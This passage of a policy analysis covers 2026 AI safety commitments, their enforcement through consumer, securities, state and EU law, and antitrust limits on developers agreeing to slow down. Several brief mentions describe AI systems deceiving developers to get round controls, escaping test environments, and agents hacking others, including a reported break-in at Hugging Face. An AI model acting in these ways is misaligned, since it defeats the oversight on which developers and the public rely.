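Government work continued after the day of the Accord. On 15 October, a White House task force on AI adopted its charter and began a 120-day term, which runs until about mid-February 2027. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force had commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The study covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

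On 3 December, members of the task force met representatives of the six signatories and set deadlines. Accounts of the meeting call Musk's company SpaceX. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as saying the meeting "adds heft" to a non-binding agreement. The White House published a statement afterwards, which CNA quotes in a report from Reuters. The statement describes some of the companies' steps in firmer terms than others, though the wording may be the White House's rather than the companies' own.

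| Promise in the Accord | Who has to act | Step set on 3 December | Date | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The company | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Internal controls | The company | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 | "committed" |
| Internal team | The company | Form the team | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
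| External auditor | The company and an outsider it hires | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Board committee | The company | Hold a committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" |
| Meetings on standards | All six companies | Coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group | None reported | "agreed" |

If a company's board committee has not met by 31 January, the company has missed an aim but has not broken a promise. News reports have already blurred this distinction. The Chinese site 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reported that the companies had promised to set up the committees by that date, which is stronger than the wording CNA quotes.

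The firmer promises are also narrower than they may sound. The companies have to announce a plan for technical controls by the end of December, but the controls don't have to be working by then. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the White House as referring to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". Each company could meet that with a document of its own, although the article's headline suggests a set of standards for the industry. It is also unclear what the controls must watch for. The White House named cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples of "critical areas", but 凤凰网 noted that the areas still had no complete definition.

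*EUA*, a report in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, states that the signatories agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum. This commitment depends on rival companies cooperating, and it has no deadline. The signatories also stressed the need for standards for auditing internal safety controls. Without such standards, six auditors could each check something different and all report that the controls work.

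The meeting does show that a convener can influence what companies promise and say publicly. In September the companies had promised four layers without dates. Nine weeks later, the administration called them back and got dates for all four. It also used the meeting to publicize its own assessment, which officials and companies jointly repeated, that recent discoveries by AI companies bearing on the security of encryption pose no "immediate and widespread threat".

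### The Paris Call

President Macron of France convened a different group on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About fifty people took part, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Many joined by video. States, companies and civil society groups signed the resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

The signatories made three main commitments. In a post on X, Macron summed up their priorities as better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. Two of the commitments show how differently this text treats governments.

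One commitment is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would include technical standards and test methods, with particular attention to misuse (in hacking and in biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons) and to the danger of people losing control of a model. The signatories also agreed to create a public repository and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, so that readers can compare them. Doing so would partly solve the problem of developers measuring the same danger in different ways. Companies could not easily build such a framework alone, and under the text, policy makers, researchers and developers have the same duty to build it.

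The other commitment concerns accountability. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories say "we" will ensure strict compliance with demanding safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. The commitment covers a model's whole life, with oversight by those authorities and independent outside evaluation. But "we" includes developers, which can comply with a standard, states, which can make others comply, and Ifri, a French institute for international relations, which can do neither. Because they all make the same promise, it is hard to tell afterwards who failed to keep it.

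The duty also depends on where a company operates. A signatory has promised to meet the national authority's standards, however demanding, but has little to comply with if the authority has set none. The promise may add more for OpenAI and Anthropic abroad than at home, where the federal government relies on voluntary cooperation.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the companies had promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but that the Call sets no shared risk limits. Two developers could therefore test a model by the same method, get the same alarming result and respond in opposite ways without either breaking its commitments. The Call also sets no deadline for finishing the promised common framework and no penalty for signatories that don't help. The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit, complained that the Call lacks effective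 enforcement.

CeSIA's complaint is fair when applied to the Call itself. Some of the authorities the Call relies on do have enforcement powers, since France, Finland and the Netherlands are members of the European Union, whose AI Act provides for fines. But that law applies to every company that offers its models in the Union, including Google and Meta, which did not sign in Paris, so signing the Call adds no further penalty. It may add a common method of testing, which regulators could later adopt.

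The signatories do not share a single English text. The French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) lists "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification" as matters on which tangible results are urgent. The Canadian version of the same sentence leaves out verification. Both governments published on 9 November, and one of them may have worked from an earlier draft. The difference changes nobody's duties, because the sentence only describes what the participants agreed was urgent. The omission is unfortunate, though, because verification would let signatories find out whether the others had kept their promises.

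### Who signed which text, and who stayed away

The Paris Call remains open to new signatures. The table uses the list that the Prime Minister of Canada published on 9 November, so names missing from the Paris column may have been added since.

| Party | White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Paris Call, list of 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed |
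| Google | Signed | No |
| Meta | Signed | No |
| Nvidia | Signed | No |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Signed | No |
| Microsoft | No | Signed |
| Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI, Synthesia | No | Signed |
| United States | Signed by the President | No |
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | No | Signed |
| LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | No | Signed |
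| China and Chinese developers | No | No |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in both columns. They can keep both sets of promises, since a company can hire an auditor for Washington and publish its test results in the Paris format. But neither can hold most of its rivals to both texts. For example, Google has promised OpenAI to attend meetings on standards, but not to use the evaluation framework that OpenAI is supposed to help build in Paris.

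Microsoft attended the White House meeting in September but signed only in Paris, for reasons that remain unclear. Zuckerberg welcomed the Accord as a commitment by "the leaders of every major American lab", which leaves out Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon signed in 2023 and at Seoul but is listed as a signatory of neither text. Hugging Face may soon belong to Nvidia, which signed the other text. Mistral and the other foreign companies were absent from Washington because the White House had gathered American companies.

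The United States is the most important absence from the Paris signatories. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, so the US government knew the terms. It most likely did not sign because the signatories wanted a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" and compliance with official standards under official oversight, while it had just chosen self-regulation. This is an inference from the two positions; Bessent did not give it as a reason. It explains less about Google and Meta, since OpenAI and Anthropic are subject to the same government and signed. Google and Meta may have disliked the terms, or may have wanted more time to decide, which the open list allowed. Stanciuc also names China among those that did not sign, so neither 2026 text covers developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, although Z.ai had joined its American rivals at Seoul.

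### What a text convened in Washington can contain

Seventeen days before the signing at the White House, Amodei asked developers to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The Accord partly meets the first request but does not limit the rate of progress. It includes no capability threshold or waiting period, so it is weaker on thresholds than the Seoul text of two years earlier, though it is stronger on audits.

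The President's views explain at least part of this. On the day he signed the Accord, Trump said that the United States should not "stifle" AI with restrictions, Hindustan Times reported. Sputnik reported that after Amodei's essay he publicly backed continued development because the country could not let China take the lead. A convener with that view is unlikely to host a signing at which six companies promise to slow down. The companies may not have wanted to make that promise either.

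The history of the June executive order is better evidence of his influence, because an earlier version is known. The earlier version gave the government up to 90 days to review a model before release. Trump cancelled the signing in May, telling reporters that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead", meaning the lead over China, according to Newsday. The order he signed in June reduced the period to 30 days and still allowed companies to decline the review.

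American officials have been willing to bring companies together to make promises about testing, auditing and internal controls, and in December they pressed the companies for dates. They could go further without changing their views on the pace of development, such as by asking the six companies for one definition of the "critical areas" or one audit standard. The task force's study of model control may give them a reason to do so. A joint promise to delay or withhold models would need a different convener, or a president with different views. France is an obvious candidate, but most of the developers that such a promise would have to cover are American, and four of the six that signed in Washington were not on Macron's list.

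## What holds a developer to a joint promise

The six companies that signed the White House Accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire an outside auditor. If one of them misses that deadline, the Accord gives nobody the right to sue it for breaking its promise. The company might still face consequences, from bad press to a regulator's demand for documents, depending on what else it has said and where it does business.

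People call a promise "binding" when they mean very different consequences, so it helps to separate three grades.

A promise is reputationally binding if the developer would lose the goodwill of people it needs, such as staff, customers and officials, by breaking it. It is indirectly binding in law if the law punishes the developer for misleading people about the promise but doesn't require the developer to keep it. It is directly binding if a statute or a contract requires the promised conduct.

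| Grade | Who can act on a breach | What they have to show | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputational | Anyone | Enough to persuade the public | Criticism, resignations, lost customers |
| Indirect, through consumer protection law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general | The company misled consumers or treated them unfairly | An order to change its conduct, sometimes money |
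| Indirect, through securities law | Investors and the US securities regulator | A false statement that mattered to investors | Damages or fines |
| Direct, by statute | The authority that the statute names | The company did not do what the statute requires | Fines, sometimes an order |
| Direct, by contract | The other parties | The company broke its side of the bargain | Damages, sometimes an order |

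The joint texts of 2023, 2024 and 2026 are not contracts between the companies that signed them. At most, concern for reputation holds these rivals to their promises to each other, so how well companies kept the older promises is a fair test of what reputation can do.

### How companies kept the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies that made the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items taken from the text, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every item and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 judgements. The whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what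 the item described.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%.

The companies did best on marking AI-generated images and sound so that people can recognise them. They averaged 92% on this commitment, although half of them made no such models and got most of their points by default. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, which was still better than the average for any other commitment. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Eleven companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The body of the paper gives 22.9% in one place, but that is impossible with eleven zeros and no full marks.)

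The results for individual commitments show a similar pattern. Every company reported what its models could do, which also promotes its products. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government, and no company kept the promise to support initiatives that help citizens understand AI.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights, so the 17% may be too low. Other scores may be too high, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children through its work with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder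 to detect.

The scores also cannot show whether signing changed what the companies did. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other companies 41%. Belonging to an industry group may help a company keep its word, but the six members are also large developers with plenty of staff to write safety documents, and the commitments suited their businesses better than those of companies such as Salesforce. OpenAI was letting outsiders test its models before it signed. To isolate the effect of signing, someone would have had to record what each company was doing in the summer of 2023, but the White House set up no system for monitoring the commitments.

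### Who published a framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because each company had to publish its safety framework by February 2025. An earlier edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of the published frameworks, named seven signatories that had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Nvidia, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). xAI had published only a draft. A later edition includes a framework from Nvidia, which leaves six without one. IBM and Samsung are partial cases. IBM summarised its existing governance practices without saying how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for on-device AI.

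Two of the six, Mistral and Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral was able to sign the Paris Call in November despite missing the deadline.

The large American developers all published something, so a public deadline and a public list may work reasonably well on companies the press watches closely. Some of their commitments were conditional, however. Google said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as this was "commercially practicable", which leaves Meta to decide how much protection it can afford.

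The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also tries to judge quality. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The experts graded practices against their own idea of safety, so a grade does not show whether a developer kept its promises. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes models that anyone can download and change, and some of the safeguards in the index make more sense for a company that keeps its models on its own servers. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek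 also did not respond to the institute's survey, which probably lowered their grades.

The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger they had named in advance. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement.

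### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's was the best known of these pledges. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer hold back development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy instead relies on a published roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

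Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. If its rivals carried on, the least careful of them would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also thought that a single company might be unable to meet some of the policy's stricter requirements, such as security against theft by a powerful state. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

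The institute's reviewers answered that the leading companies were changing their own standards and had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They advised Anthropic to restore the old commitment. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, said of the industry in general that companies now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

As Anthropic argues, pausing alone would probably achieve little if several rivals were close behind. But the pledge mattered only in a close race, since a company with a comfortable lead can stop for a few months without losing much. The new policy removes the promise in the situation where the public had most reason to want it. Anthropic also had strong rivals when it made the promise in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was ahead of its own models, so it could have made the same argument against pausing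 alone then. The difference by 2026 was that it had less hope that rivals and governments would follow its example.

A condition about a company's lead also works badly as a rule for everyone, because only one developer can be well ahead of all the others. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta copied Anthropic's condition, at most one of the four would have to hold back at any given time, and in a close race none of them would. Each company would also judge for itself how large its lead was.

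It is doubtful whether version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy broke the company's promise at Seoul to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep below its own thresholds. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces a clause under which the signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future" if they explain the changes in public updates, and Anthropic did explain its change. A company can apparently escape much of what it promised at Seoul by revising its policy and explaining the revision publicly. METR's *Published company policies* lists four more versions of Anthropic's policy since February.

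Anthropic drew some criticism for the change but still came first in the institute's ranking five months later. Concern for its reputation seems to have been too weak to hold the company to its pledge. That concern may have somewhat influenced what Anthropic did afterwards, since the company delayed its next training run in November even though no promise in force required it to.

### When a broken promise misleads the public

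American consumer protection law offers an indirect way to enforce a safety promise. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company for deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The usual result is an order requiring the company to change its conduct, with heavy fines possible if it later violates the order.

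The FTC is now investigating AI developers on this basis. News of the probe came out on 30 September 2026, when *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked it to security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. On 14 October the agency sent the two companies civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency wants documents about the incidents and the companies' safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also plans to make senior executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later. Curi relies on an unnamed source, but an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following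 safety failures*.

The request for marketing materials is the most relevant to safety promises, because the agency could use them to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. On the same day, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

The FTC may not need to prove that anybody lied. It has used its powers against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable for the harm if agents they instruct in a security test end up hacking someone.

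None of these accounts describes the probe as an attempt to enforce the Accord or the Seoul commitments, and such a case would be difficult. A promise about the future deceives people only if the company never meant to keep it, or let them go on relying on it after a change of plan. A developer that announces a weaker policy before acting on it has a good defence. The FTC would have a better case against a false statement of present fact. For example, if a signatory of the Accord claimed in January to have an independent auditor and had none, that could be deceptive if the claim mattered to customers. The 3 December deadlines make statements of present fact more likely, because they give reporters and officials a reason to ask each company whether it has done what it agreed to do.

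Ferguson also helps lead the White House task force that set those deadlines. The administration therefore has the companies' promises and an agency with subpoena power, although the administration controls how aggressively the agency uses that power. A rival developer has less power to enforce a promise. It can sue for false advertising under federal law, but it must show that the false safety claim appeared in advertising or promotion and caused it to lose business.

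### When a broken promise misleads investors

Under securities law, a company that makes a false statement about something important to investors may have to compensate those who lost money when the truth came out. The rules are stricter for a flotation, where buyers of newly issued shares can sue over a false statement in the registration document without proving intent to deceive. Anthropic has been exposed to such claims since its flotation in November, and its filing describes its safety governance at length. Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have faced the ordinary rules for years.

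American courts are reluctant to treat a company's stated ideals as factual claims. Shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive resigned for breaking the company's published ethics code, and a federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2017. The judges held that the code was aspirational because it described how people at the company ought to behave and did not guarantee that they would. A court would probably treat "we are committed to safe AI" the same way, but it would not treat "we tested this model for thirty days before release" as aspirational, because that is a statement of fact.

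Investors also recover only what they have lost. If a developer quietly skipped a test and released a successful product early, its shares might rise, and the shareholders would have nothing to claim even though the developer had put the public at risk. Securities law therefore works best against broken promises that lead to expensive accidents.

### What a contract between developers would add

Of these routes, only a contract would let one developer sue another simply for breaking its promise. If competition law allowed it, OpenAI and Anthropic could sign a contract to each wait thirty days before releasing a new model, and OpenAI could sue if Anthropic released its model on day ten.

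OpenAI would then have to prove its loss, which might be customers who moved to Claude during those twenty days. Damages would not cover the danger to everyone else, since contract law normally compensates only the parties. The two companies could instead agree in advance on a sum owed for a breach, as builders do for late completion, but US courts enforce such a sum only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss.

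### State and European laws that make a policy compulsory

Legislators have avoided some of these problems by legally requiring developers to follow their own policies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each developer still decides most of what goes into its framework. The state attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own rules.

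Under SB 53, a developer may make a material change to its policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Two months after the law came into force, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. That pledge was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic covers its duties under California's law and the EU's AI Act in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Companies have an incentive to keep their more ambitious promises out of compliance documents, which prosecutors will read.

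New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting accidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has a similar measure, SB 315.

Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes one way to meet duties that the AI Act already imposes. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have taken no public position. Meta declined, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta therefore has to show in some other way that it obeys the Act.

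| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, code of practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Who enforces | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
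| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny for companies that have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power. A state lawsuit might still hurt them by bringing documents to light. A European fine could run to billions for a company the size of Google.

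The state laws also define a reportable incident quite narrowly. Both cover four events: a theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face was clearly a loss of control, but nobody is known to have been hurt. OpenAI would have had to report it under these definitions only if the agents' conduct met one of the other three descriptions. The one about deception is the most plausible, but lawyers could dispute whether it applies.

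Of these measures, the EU code comes closest to a common rule, since every signatory of its safety chapter reports incidents on the same timetable and answers to the same authority. The code also requires regular updates after an incident and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. But developers owe these duties to the Commission, not to one another. If Mistral ignored the code, OpenAI could complain to the Commission, as anyone could, but it would have no right to demand that Mistral comply.

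For the same reason, none of these laws turns parallel pledges into a shared commitment, but they do provide part of what one would need. A developer cannot withdraw from SB 53 simply by announcing it, and it knows that its large rivals cannot either. This may reassure a company that is willing to report its accidents but does not want to be the only one doing so.

### The federal proposals in December 2026

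Congress has not yet passed a comparable national law. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July with co-sponsors including Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-November it had eleven co-sponsors from both parties.

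The bill would also create a power that goes far beyond anything in the joint texts. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A developer that found something alarming in testing could then no longer carry on regardless, at least in what the Secretary judged to be an emergency.

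The Senate has made less progress. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Senators then left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. A proposal from Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar has not become law. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a plan under which independent auditors would verify that developers meet federal safeguards before they release a model. She may soon chair the committee, because Democrats won both chambers in November.

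The Democrats' majorities are 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers. A safety law will therefore need Republican votes and probably the signature of President Trump, who chose self-regulation in September. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

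Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte has not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. The July bill was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards, which could have displaced much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Trahan's version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, so California could still require more of developers than federal law does.

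## What competition law allows rivals to agree

An agreement among AI developers to delay releasing models can be illegal in both the United States and Europe. Developers would not need such an agreement if Congress ordered all of them to wait. Two companies that only warn each other about a security hole face little legal risk. A joint standard or a shared release rule could be lawful or unlawful, depending on how the companies design it.

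### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". To prove a violation, the government or a private plaintiff must show that at least two separate companies made an agreement and that the agreement unreasonably restrains competition.

A developer that acts alone cannot break this rule. Anthropic was free to delay its next training run in November, and OpenAI would have been free to copy the delay if it decided to do so independently. Because each developer decides for itself, parallel pledges are weak promises but the safest kind legally. Developers with minority stakes in one another are still separate companies, so the rule applies to agreements between them.

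A jury can infer an agreement from a private conversation followed by matching conduct, even if nothing was signed. A public offer can also lead to enforcement. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, because its chief executive had told investors on an earnings call that the company would end a price war if its only rival did the same. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, which it can pursue even if nobody accepts. A developer that publicly offers to slow down if its rivals do is making the same kind of offer. An action against it seems unlikely, though, because the developer has a far better reason for its offer and is also addressing the public and the government.

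Courts treat some agreements between rivals as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without asking whether they did any harm in the particular case. These include price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up customers and bare agreements to limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The companies can then point to its benefits to competition, and the plaintiff can answer that a milder agreement would have brought the same benefits.

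Agreements to limit output are automatically illegal because they work like price fixing. If the three bakers who supply a town agree to bake half as many loaves, bread becomes scarce and its price rises, even if they never discuss money. AI developers that agreed on a delay would keep better models off the market, though they wouldn't limit the use of existing ones. Customers would keep paying for older models while the developers spent less on competing with each other. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could see this as an agreement to limit the quantity, quality or pace of production.

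The penalties make lawyers cautious. A company can face a criminal fine of $100 million or more, its executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

Courts sometimes weigh the effects of an agreement to limit output instead of condemning it automatically. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court did this with a college sports association's cap on televised football games because teams cannot run a league without agreeing on some things, but the association still lost. AI developers would have trouble persuading a court to weigh their agreement in the same way, since OpenAI does not need Anthropic's cooperation to make a model.

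### Why safety is a weak defence

The most awkward precedent for AI developers is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' society had forbidden its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners, which would make bridges and buildings less safe.

The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true. Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so a defendant could not argue that "competition itself is unreasonable". The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

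The engineers' argument resembles the best argument for pacing AI, which is that each company hurries because its rivals do, and this makes models less safe. A judge who followed the 1978 decision could accept this argument and still rule against the companies.

Companies may still argue that an agreement makes competition work better. Buyers cannot easily tell how safe a model is, so a trustworthy common test could help them choose the safer one. The engineers could not argue this, because their rule kept information from clients. The defence works best for dangers to the buyer, such as a model that damages its customer's own systems. It works less well for a biological attack, whose victims may never have bought anything from the developer.

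### The European rule

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include limits on production and on "technical development", so it is more explicit than the Sherman Act about the kind of restraint a joint slowdown would involve. A prohibited agreement is void, and the European Commission can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

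Unlike section 1, Article 101 contains an exemption test. An agreement that restricts competition is lawful if it meets all four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- It contains no restriction that the companies could do without.
- It does not let them eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

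The companies normally judge for themselves whether they meet the test, and they carry the burden of proof if the Commission or a rival disagrees. Safer models could count as technical progress. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, companies can also count benefits to society at large if the people who benefit overlap substantially with the customers in the market. Because so many Europeans use AI models, developers could make this argument more easily in Brussels than in an American court. The last condition would be harder to meet, because a pause by every leading developer would end competition over new frontier models for as long as it lasted.

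Under the 2023 guidelines, a standard normally raises no problem if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use the result on fair terms. A new chapter gives further reassurance about sustainability agreements, which cover social aims and human rights as well as the environment. Developers could argue that preventing an AI catastrophe belongs in that chapter, although it was not written for them.

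European law applies to agreements that affect competition in Europe, wherever the companies signed them. A waiver from Congress would therefore not protect OpenAI and Anthropic from the European Commission.

### Three disputes about carmakers

Carmakers have been cooperating for longer than AI developers to reduce a harm that falls largely on other people. Three disputes about pollution show where that cooperation can go wrong.

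In January 1969, the US Department of Justice sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four largest American carmakers over a joint programme on pollution controls that dated back to the 1950s. The companies had shared their patents with each other for free. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to install devices before jointly set dates and not to seek publicity for their own solutions. Such an agreement would have left each company little reason to be first. The case ended that autumn in a consent decree, a court order that the companies accepted without admitting wrongdoing. It barred them from restraining each other's work on pollution controls. A joint AI safety programme could face a similar lawsuit if its members agreed to adopt new safeguards only when all of them were ready.

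The second dispute followed a July 2019 deal between California and four carmakers, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen, on emissions limits stricter than those the first Trump administration was planning. The Justice Department opened an inquiry into whether the four had also made an agreement with each other, and closed it in February 2020 without taking action. One of the department's lawyers later told Congress that its leaders had opened the inquiry a day after the President attacked the deal on Twitter. The inquiry produced no ruling, but it shows that a good cause and a state government's support may not prevent an investigation. The five developers that have each agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models are in a similar position to the carmakers, though the federal government is friendlier to them.

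The worst precedent for developers is a July 2021 decision in which the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. From 2009 to 2014 the companies had held technical meetings about systems that clean diesel exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. They had the technology to clean the exhaust better than the law required, and they agreed not to compete by doing so. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on limits to technical development, with no price fixing.

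The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were lawful, such as agreeing on a standard opening for the AdBlue tank. By analogy, AI developers could probably agree on a format for reporting test results, but they could not agree to make their models no safer than the law requires. A common safety rule should therefore be a minimum that any developer may exceed.

### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

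Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agree that when a model escapes from a test environment, its developer will tell the others within three days how it got out. An American court would judge this agreement under the rule of reason, looking mainly at what the reports contain. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that a similar exchange, properly designed sharing of cyber threat information, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, their statement covered technical information such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output, costs or strategic plans.

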